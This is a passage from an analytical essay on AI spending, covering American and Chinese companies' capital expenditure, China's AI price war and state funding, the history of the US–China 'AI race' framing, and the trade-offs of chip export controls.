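The demand explanation also depends on how the hyperscalers' customers fund their orders. Anthropic, for example, runs its AI on Google's chips, and Google can count its orders as demand. Those orders reflect demand from AI users if Anthropic pays for them with money from its own customers. But if a frontier developer pays with money from investors who want it to beat other developers, the spending is still driven by a race, this time among developers rather than hyperscalers. As developers sell shares to the public, their accounts should show whether their revenue is keeping up with what they pay for compute. BCG estimates that each gigawatt of capacity opening in 2026 must bring in about $15 billion of revenue to cover its costs.

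Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted that the American boom would probably end in "massive capital destruction" as cheaper Chinese models took market share. Porat called it "illogical" to think that Alphabet could be short of capacity and still fail to earn a return. But an airline can fill every seat and still lose money if its fares are too low. A shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence of what prices will be in 2029, when Meta and its competitors will have opened data centres that are now under construction.

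People who see the spending as a contest argue that no company can safely stop while its rivals continue. Subhani calls it "a game of chicken nobody can quit". He points to scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. A company that cuts its compute while competitors add to theirs should therefore expect to have a worse model. This explains why dropping out would put a company at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the companies would spend less if they had no rivals.

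It is also too early to conclude much from the companies' continued spending plans. They announced these plans in the same week as the sell-off, so they had no time to change them in response. Their spending over the following year will be much more informative, as will some figures that they don't routinely publish.

| Figure | If customers' demand drives spending | If rivalry drives spending |
|---|---|---|
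| New capacity with a paying customer before construction starts | Most of it | Much less |
| Revenue compared with the cost of the compute that earns it | Steady | Falls as competitors' data centres open |
| A company's plans after its own orders weaken | It cuts them | It keeps to them while rivals keep spending |
| A company's plans after a rival raises its own, with orders unchanged | No change | It raises them if it is ahead or level |

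The second row compares revenue with cost because the price of AI falls so quickly that revenue per chip or per answer could drop even in a healthy market. A fall in that ratio would still be ambiguous, since it could also happen if companies had overestimated demand. The last two rows are better tests because they separate customer demand from rivals' actions.

For now, the demand explanation fits Microsoft best. It has a large backlog and positive free cash flow, and it spent less than planned only because it couldn't get the capacity. Meta is the hardest to explain this way, because it has no large cloud business with customers waiting for capacity, and most of its return on AI comes from better-targeted advertising. Its capex rose by 80% in a year, while its operating profit, excluding a large legal charge, rose by about 11%. Meta does have users for Muse, its personal AI agent, but it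 expects Muse to become profitable only after cost efficiency improves more than tenfold. Much of Meta's spending is a bet on demand that doesn't exist yet, which Zuckerberg justified by citing the danger of building too slowly.

Amazon and Alphabet are in between, and the two explanations are hard to separate for them because strong demand also gives rivals more to fight over. Demand seems enough to explain why they are building so much. Rivalry may explain why they are building so fast, since a company with no competitors could make its customers wait. On the October call, Jassy said that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that "that's not the world that we live in".

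## Competition among Chinese technology companies

In BCG's survey, only 8% of chief executives in Greater China felt mainly pressured to invest in AI, but China's largest technology companies give a different impression. On 16 November 2026 Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published an article that called AI a matter of life and death and warned that anyone who fails to embrace it will be displaced. Two days later it announced third-quarter capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier (郑, 2026, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*).

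### Adopters and their suppliers

The survey and the rivalry mostly involve different companies. BCG surveyed chief executives across many industries, most of whom run companies that adopt AI rather than supply it. Only a handful of Chinese companies supply AI on a large scale. Even if all their chief executives felt pressured, they would hardly change the result in a sample of about 60.

Rivalry among Chinese AI suppliers keeps prices low for the companies that use their models. *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites estimates by the testing company Artificial Analysis that a standard task costs between $0.04 and $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and between $2 and $4 on Anthropic's best. A manufacturer with a million such tasks a year would pay at most $500,000 for one of those Chinese models and at least $2 million for Anthropic's. At Chinese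 prices, a company that starts a year late can catch up for little money, so it has less reason to worry about a rival's head start.

Cheap models can't be the whole explanation, because British companies can download the same open-weight models and their chief executives reported the most pressure. Another possible explanation is that Chinese adopters' rivals are not moving very fast. Reuters' *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a commentary from 2025, describes Chinese companies as slow to buy business software. But most companies in BCG's Greater China sample planned large AI budgets for 2026, so they don't seem to be moving slowly. Chinese executives may also be hiding fear behind confidence, as Indian executives seem to be. BCG could partly settle the question by publishing technology companies' answers separately.

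### How much Chinese companies spend

The most detailed account of the suppliers' spending is *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group. It covers 13 companies: the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the equipment maker Huawei, three telecoms operators, the AI developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and four independent data-centre operators. Rhodium expects spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and by another 39% in 2027. The forecast also includes TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which is not among the 13 but accounts for more of the 2026 increase than any other company. Rhodium estimates American data-centre investment at about $800 billion in 2026 and the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American level.

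Forecasts from the credit-rating agency Moody's give nearly the same ratio. According to Caixin, Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, and the six largest American hyperscalers to spend more than $785 billion in 2026. The Chinese figure is therefore 18–21% of the American one. Moody's counts all capital expenditure, while Rhodium counts only AI infrastructure, so the two ratios are close partly by chance.

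The gap was wider in 2025. Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* cites a UBS Securities estimate that leading Chinese internet companies would spend about a tenth as much as their American peers that year. UBS also found that big Chinese cloud companies spent 10% of their revenue on capex, compared with 27% for American ones. By the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capex had risen to 39% of revenue, close to Alphabet's 40%, while Alibaba's was 19%.

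The same money also buys more data centres in China, where land and construction are cheaper. Caixin cites International Energy Agency figures that put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 gigawatts in China, more than half the American total. These figures don't account for which chips the data centres use, and they include data centres that do little AI work.

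Rhodium also found that revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of the year's infrastructure spending, a figure journalists have often repeated (Stan, 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*). That revenue, about $10.7 billion a year at the recent rate of sales, comes from seven developers, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Several of these developers are not among the 13 companies.

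The comparison makes the spending look more reckless than it is, because data centres last for years and also earn money from customers who rent computing power without buying a model. Alibaba's cloud business alone took in 61 billion yuan in the third quarter. In the United States, revenue of $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic equals only 13% of the $800 billion invested. American labs earn about ten times as much as Chinese ones, but less than twice as much relative to their country's investment.

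### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba, the online retailer that leads China's cloud market, says its spending is mostly a response to demand. Its capex for July to September was 50.5 billion yuan, 60% more than a year earlier. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that the company attributed the rise to strong customer demand, more expensive chip components and the timing of its purchases. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). These stated reasons suggest that confidence is driving the spending, and cloud revenue grew by 53%.

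Alibaba's free cash flow for the quarter was still negative, at minus 34.5 billion yuan. Its AI lab and applications, including the Qwen chatbot, lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. The company had earlier promised to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and its capital expenditure in two quarters equalled 31% of that sum. In August it sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares to help pay for AI. Its shopping business has less to contribute than it used to. 虎嗅网 reports that the e-commerce group's profit fell by 44% in the year to March 2026, mainly because of another price war, with JD.com and Meituan. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

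Tencent sounds more like a company under pressure, although its life-and-death article may also have been meant to prepare investors for the results. Its sixfold increase in capex is partly due to a low starting point, because capex fell in 2025 when Tencent had trouble getting AI chips. The capex figure also excludes advance payments for computing power, which appear in operating cash flow. Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, and 郑 reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without these payments, which means they came to about 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capex. Tencent went from having 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt in June to having 13.7 billion more debt than cash at the end of September. Its AI products also reduced the quarter's operating profit by about 15 billion yuan.

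ByteDance is privately owned and discloses much less. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027. The 2026 amount is half of Rhodium's estimate for China, so the national total depends heavily on one company's unconfirmed plans.

More than 200 million people use ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, every day, yet it earns less than 1 million yuan a day. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. If people start to search and shop through a chatbot, its owner could take some of that advertising. Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) describes the rivalry as a fight over the "gateways" through which people search, communicate and shop. Tencent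 has WeChat to protect, and Alibaba has its shopping sites. The fear of losing existing business, as in the contest with a penalty for the loser, explains ByteDance's spending on Doubao better than expected subscription income does.

### The chip rules of November 2026

On the day Tencent published its article, the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese developers had been renting such chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, because American rules kept the best ones out of mainland China.

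Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to revise their budgets for 2027. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia products and rentals to Chinese suppliers. One source expected Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba planned to buy more from its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance planned to spend more on chips it designs itself. Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in 2027.

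Moving the money will be hard, because Chinese chip factories can't meet the demand and the new rules also make it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad. Some of the money may go unspent. Three of AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, which makes Rhodium's forecast of 39% growth in 2027 look too high.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the chip shortage, "It sets everyone back in China." That is a consolation for companies that mainly compete with each other, because their rivals are held back too. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a market worth 100, a shortage that limited each to spending 15 instead of 25 would still leave each with an even chance of winning, and would raise its expected profit from 25 to 35. The real shortage affects companies less evenly, since Alibaba and ByteDance have their own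 chip designs and Tencent depends more on suppliers such as Huawei. It also doesn't help any of them compete with American companies.

### How the price war works

Chinese AI is cheap partly because so many companies sell it. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* counts at least 130 large language models in China by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total and many of them nearly identical. People in the industry called the competition the "hundred model war". Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model by 97%, to 0.0005 yuan per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. ByteDance cut its Doubao prices by up to 63%.

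Open weights make it hard to stop prices from falling. Suppose a developer has spent 600 million yuan training a model that costs 2 yuan per million tokens to run. It might charge 10 yuan if the model is closed and customers like it. But if the weights are public, any cloud company can run the same model without having paid for the training, and competition might push the price down to 2.5 yuan.

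| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | 10 yuan | 2.5 yuan |
| Running cost per million tokens | 2 yuan | 2 yuan |
| Left over to pay for training | 8 yuan | 0.5 yuan |
| Sales needed to recover 600 million yuan | 75 trillion tokens | 1,200 trillion tokens |

The developer of the open model must sell 16 times as much to recover its costs. It will still match the lower price because it has already spent the money on training and 0.5 yuan is better than nothing.

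Some suppliers don't need to recover their costs by selling models. Alibaba gives Qwen away and charges for the computing power to run it, while ByteDance earns its money from advertising and shopping. DeepSeek can draw on the trading profits of the hedge fund behind it. Developers that mostly sell models have to match these companies' prices. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%. Another difficulty is that, as Goldman Sachs notes, Chinese businesses and consumers rarely pay for software.

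A company can charge low prices without selling at a loss. DeepSeek charges developers far less than Anthropic does, but its gross margin on those sales is reportedly 83%, about the same as Anthropic's, because its models are cheap to run.

Reuters argued in 2025 that China's small AI budgets reinforce themselves, because price cuts keep returns low, low returns make shareholders less enthusiastic, and companies then invest less. It cited a forecast that Alibaba's cloud margin would reach only 9.2% in 2027. In 2026, however, AI investment doubled while prices were still low, which contradicts part of this argument. Alibaba's cloud margin was already 14.5% in the third quarter, but the company had begun to report its AI applications separately, so the figures may not be comparable. The argument better explains the spending gap with the United States, where Amazon's cloud margin of 39% leaves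 it far more from each sale to spend on data centres.

Most Chinese labs and cloud companies raised prices during 2026. ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at up to 500 yuan, and DeepSeek began to charge more at busy times. But in August Semafor reported that a price war was again threatening margins, just as Alibaba and Tencent were turning to business customers for profit.

### Cheap AI and wide use

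Chinese companies have competed so much on price partly because they had fewer chips to buy and their customers were less willing to pay. Rivalry alone can't explain it, since rivalry among American companies has produced enormous data centres. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, describes how Chinese developers responded to export restrictions and tighter finance by making their models more efficient and trying to attract more users.

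Companies competing for users can spend on free services and low prices instead of on buildings, and this spending appears in their accounts as losses rather than capex. Alibaba's lab and applications and Tencent's AI products together cost about 26 billion yuan in the third quarter, or about a fifth of the two companies' combined capex. Alibaba blamed its larger loss partly on the cost of running the Qwen app. Comparisons of Chinese and American capex therefore leave out some of what Chinese companies spend competing with each other.

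The head of China's National Data Administration put the country's daily consumption of AI tokens at about 140 trillion in March 2026, compared with 100 billion at the start of 2024. Token consumption has grown much faster than the number of people and companies using AI, because AI agents use so many tokens. Tencent's WorkBuddy agent has somewhat more than 10 million daily users, who together consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, an average of up to 10 million each.

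### What the state pays for and what it warns against

The Chinese government explicitly aims for wide use of AI, and its AI+ programme seeks to bring the technology into manufacturing, healthcare, transport, communications and public administration. The programme suits what Chinese suppliers already sell, because a factory detecting faulty parts, for example, usually needs a cheap and reliable model more than the world's best.

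State money reaches AI companies mainly through guidance funds, which invest public capital in industries that the government favours. In January 2025 two ministries set up a fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI, and a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan for several priority industries followed within a year. Caixin's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) described plans to channel another 500 billion yuan through state policy banks to AI and other emerging sectors. According to Rhodium, state funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. They prefer hardware, and government funds have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, while private investors mostly fund models and applications. Banks can accept servers, but not researchers' talent, as security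 for a loan.

Wang explains how this money makes companies crowd into the same business. When Beijing names a priority, provinces redirect their funds towards it, private investors follow, and founders go where the money is. The national funds may plan for 15 or 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause that can force a company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target, such as a date for going public. An official who backs the same industry as every other province is in much the same position as the manager who would rather fail alongside others than alone.

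One result was a rush to build data centres. Officials and companies proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and have since scrapped over 100. Many finished data centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity. They went unused even though China is short of computing power, because a developer that needs thousands of advanced chips in one place has little use for a half-empty building with older chips.

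Chinese commentators call this kind of competition *neijuan*, or "involution", in which everyone works harder for shrinking returns. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, described the hundred model war as "a significant waste of resources", and President Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. The government has drafted a ban on selling below cost and tightened approval of new data centres. In November 2026 an official Communist Party publication warned against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026).

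Wang reports that many observers doubt the government will enforce this strictly, because low prices help spread AI through the economy. The doubt seems justified, since officials responsible for AI+ benefit from price cuts. Overcapacity in electric cars also left China with companies that could undercut their competitors abroad, even though it ruined many investors.

### Money or chips

Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told The New York Times that finance "will be probably more decisive" in the long run than American limits on chips, the focus of most discussion of what holds Chinese AI back. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of their income comes from shopping, entertainment and advertising, which bring in less when Chinese households cut spending. Chinese AI companies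 also rely heavily on selling shares, and the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology companies, fell 43% between late July and 20 November. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company "simply can't afford to train the largest models".

Wang disagrees, arguing that a shortage of funding is not what limits Chinese AI companies and that foreign governments could influence them more by restricting the markets they sell to. Some evidence supports her view, even after the stock market's fall. Four leading start-ups, including DeepSeek, raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about twenty times as much as in all of 2025. The largest companies can also borrow cheaply. ByteDance sought $20 billion and borrowed $29.6 billion at a lower cost, as Dina (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. Tencent's long-term bank loans had a median interest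 rate of 2.8% in 2025, while American hyperscalers paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds.

So far, chip supply has limited the large platforms more than money has. Tencent had plenty of cash in 2025 but spent less when it couldn't get chips, then spent six times as much once supplies improved. The companies also began rewriting their 2027 budgets within weeks of the new American rules, although their bank loans had not changed. Wright may still prove correct about the longer run, since Tencent no longer has that cash. The two limits also make each other worse, because a company limited to weaker chips must buy more of them to do the same work.

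Money matters more for the start-ups. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised about $16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion. Chinese investors have provided enough for several developers to stay in business and keep cutting prices, but far less than the three American companies can spend on training.

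The state could close some of this gap. Rhodium estimates that AI will make up only 1.5% to 2% of China's total investment even in 2027. But Rhodium expects further state money to go to chips rather than the labs that train models.

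## How the idea of a US–China race arose and changed policy

Chinese AI companies compete mostly with one another, but politicians in Washington tend to talk about them as one team that the United States has to beat. This way of talking dates from about 2017. Since then, people who talk this way have changed their minds several times about what the winner would get, and they have used the idea of a race to argue for contradictory policies.

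### What winning meant, 2017 to 2025

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan for AI, available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also set targets for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It hoped that AI would also strengthen national defence, improve services for an ageing population and help to keep society stable.

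Parts of the plan read as if its drafters feared falling behind. They wrote that developed countries were already trying to "seize the initiative", and that China lacked high-end chips and original results in basic theory. The drafters were also following Chinese companies rather than leading them. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that the technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets.

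Transformer's May 2026 investigation, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, traces American fears of losing such a race to this plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

The fear became official advice in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, called China "an AI peer in many areas" and wrote that America had to win the AI competition that was sharpening its rivalry with China. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence services to be "AI-ready" by 2025, $40 billion for AI research, and perhaps $35 billion for making chips at home.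 *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, set the goal of long-term American leadership in technology, which has no end point because a leader can always lose the lead later. The commission also recommended a regular dialogue with China and only a "targeted disentanglement" of the two countries' technology industries, but people who cite the report as the start of the race usually leave out these recommendations.

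In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a race that would end with superintelligence. He reasoned that a country with superintelligent AI would have the equivalent of billions of tireless scientists, who could do decades of military research in a few years. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours. He thought the leader could probably even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He also wanted a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could slow down at a dangerous moment without losing its lead, unlike a country only two months ahead.

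Each step of this argument is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories improved their security. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and did not claim that the Chinese leadership was already racing. Many people who repeated his conclusion left out the "if and when".

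On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. American AI shares fell sharply, and RealClearMarkets (2025) published a call to treat AI as this generation's space race. Several commentators compared the release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, according to Arena Magazine. Winning now meant having better models than China's, and the gap had become frighteningly small. The comparison was loose, because Sputnik came from a government programme, while R1 was a private company's open-weight model that Americans could use too.

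Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 was released. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 was good evidence that a Chinese developer was close behind, but it was hardly evidence about the order, since the developer could have built an equally strong model whether or not American rules had slowed anybody down.

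Six months later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan describes yet another prize: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and will also gain economic and military benefits. To win, according to the plan, America must get other countries to build on its chips, models and applications. The plan compares this to the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts walked on the Moon. Market share, however, can rise or fall every year, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described a competition with "no clear prize or finish line".

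| Source | What the winner would have | When the race would end |
|---|---|---|
| China's plan, 2017 | World-leading research and a 1-trillion-yuan industry | No end, but a target date of 2030 |
| US security commission, 2021 | A lasting lead in technology and an AI-ready military | No end |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Military dominance | When one side reaches superintelligence well ahead |
| Reaction to DeepSeek, 2025 | Better models than the other side | No end |
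| White House plan, 2025 | The largest AI ecosystem and control of standards | No end |

Only Aschenbrenner's version is a race in the strict sense. The others are ordinary rivalries, in which a country that comes second this year can still recover. But his version justifies the most drastic measures, and a politician who says "we must win the AI race" can use the same urgency to promote policies that are much closer to export promotion.

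### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a longer extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger forms of the story come almost exclusively from the West. Many of the people who tell it stand to gain investment or looser regulation. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

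The Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, supplies much of the evidence about who gains from the idea of a race. Its earliest example is from 2017, when, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company, OpenAI, would need billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

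Companies have also used China to argue against regulation. At a 2018 Senate hearing about the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A Meta-funded group, the American Edge Project, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that helped China gain "global AI superiority".

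OpenAI's submission to the drafters of the 2025 Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, in connection with every proposal. The company gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government offices and let developers train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI probably chose this reason to suit its audience, since it used the same one to support everything it wanted, though all these policies may also help America compete.

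The evidence from military contracts is weaker. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a Defense Department contract worth $249 million in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But Palantir's business is selling software to governments, so it would have bid for such work without any talk of a race.

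The companies also want different policies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, asks for tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such limits "misguided". Each says its own policy is how America wins. The idea of a race therefore serves opposing industry interests, and it may have spread so widely because almost anyone can use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms".

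Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking on China, and the article discloses this. Transformer is probably not protecting the foundation, since it criticises the foundation's past grants. However, people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, as the foundation does, also have a reason to want the race story discredited.

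### The case that the rivalry is real

If someone profits from the claim that the US and China are in an AI race, that is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some people who make it have no obvious financial stake in it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples that include President Biden, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell.

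China's leaders have said openly that they want to lead in AI, so American officials could conclude from those statements, without lobbyists' help, that China was competing. The 2017 plan calls for a "first-mover advantage" and for occupying "the commanding heights of AI technology". At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software.

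The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, includes a line about exploring ways to develop general AI. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that a race needs two willing competitors doesn't rule out a race between US and Chinese companies, even if only one government believes in it.

China's State Council also wrote in 2017 that civilian and military researchers should share results and resources, and that AI should "elevate national defense strength". The Pinsker Centre's opinion piece *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* describes a contract for university researchers in Shanghai who had studied how AI could direct weapons in automated "kill webs" at sea. It also describes police in Xinjiang using AI to rate how suspicious individuals are. One opinion piece is weak evidence for any particular programme,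 but it would be odd if China's armed forces were not working on AI when America's are.

The hardest argument to answer is that China could start racing later, and a government that waited for proof of this might get it too late. China may be spending little on AGI because it can't get the chips or because its leaders don't yet believe in it, and either could change. Aschenbrenner expected Chinese leaders to take notice once AI began to automate software engineering and earn large revenues, and both have now happened.

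### What Chinese policy pays for

China's government has not done what a government racing to superintelligence probably would, which is to gather its best chips in a few places, give them to its strongest developers and pay for very large training runs. Transformer's investigation found no concerted move to centralise compute, and the local rush to build data centres spread it around the country. State funds have also invested more in hardware than in models. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total by the time of the investigation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

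The Chinese government's blueprint for the AI+ programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed every industry without making whoever had them first permanently dominant. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Some of the country's best-known AI scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. They think a system would need a body and experience of the physical world.

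China's spending on chips could reflect either fear of losing access to foreign chips or preparation for a later race. American export limits strengthen that fear, but they can't have created it, because the State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses five years before the limits began. Evidence of a race might instead be an order reserving scarce chips for one developer, or a state-funded training centre far bigger than any company needs.

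Public documents also can't show what a secret military programme is doing, and Rendall and colleagues limit their conclusion to what China does and says in public. That evidence supports the 2021 commission's claim that China wants to lead in AI, for economic and military reasons, and has made rapid progress. There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is racing America to superintelligence. American developers are racing each other to build it, and the Chinese developers who say they want it have much less money. Rendall and colleagues add that the claim could still become true, because Chinese leaders who believe that America is racing may feel that they have to race as well.

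### Withholding chips and selling them

The idea of a race has shaped export controls more than any other policy. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Over the next two years, several of its officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got it first would keep the advantage permanently. Chips seemed to be the only thing America could withhold that China could not easily replace. In January 2025 the administration went further and proposed rules for chip sales to most of the world, which angered allies, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

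Trump rescinded those rules and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that in May 2025 Sacks defended chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates by citing the need "to win the AI race". The Action Plan then combined the two approaches by promising to sell complete packages of American AI to allies and to tighten the controls that deny compute to China, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

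The administration then also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger this caused among security experts. The administration later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

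A person could hold either view without hypocrisy, depending on how long the race lasts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Chinese factories produce 40 units of compute this year and that American companies could sell China another 100 units every year. If they do, Chinese output grows by 20% a year. If they don't, it grows by 50% a year, because Chinese customers have to buy at home and their business helps domestic factories expand.

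| Year | China's new compute if America sells | If America withholds |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 140 | 40 |
| After one year | 148 | 60 |
| After two years | 158 | 90 |
| After three years | 169 | 135 |
| After four years | 183 | 203 |

Withholding chips leaves China with less new compute than selling them would for three more years, and with more from the fourth. If old chips stay in use, China's total stock becomes larger under withholding in the sixth year. Anyone who thinks AGI will decide everything within three years should therefore withhold chips, while anyone who thinks the contest is for customers over the next twenty years has a reason to sell. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", which fits the administration's choice to sell.

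The result depends on the two growth rates, which nobody knows. Chinese companies' turn to domestic chips after the American rules of November 2026 partly supports Sacks's view. But Chinese chip factories are already overstretched, so extra customers may not make them grow much faster, in which case withholding chips would work for longer. Both sides believe in the race, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because each can accuse the other of helping China to win.

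The controls also intensify the rivalry that prompted them. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which America takes more aggressive measures to slow Chinese AI and China looks for leverage in return, possibly over Taiwan. If that happens, American officials will have stronger evidence of Chinese hostility than they had at the start, though some of that hostility will be a reaction to American policy.

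### State laws, the Pentagon and building permits

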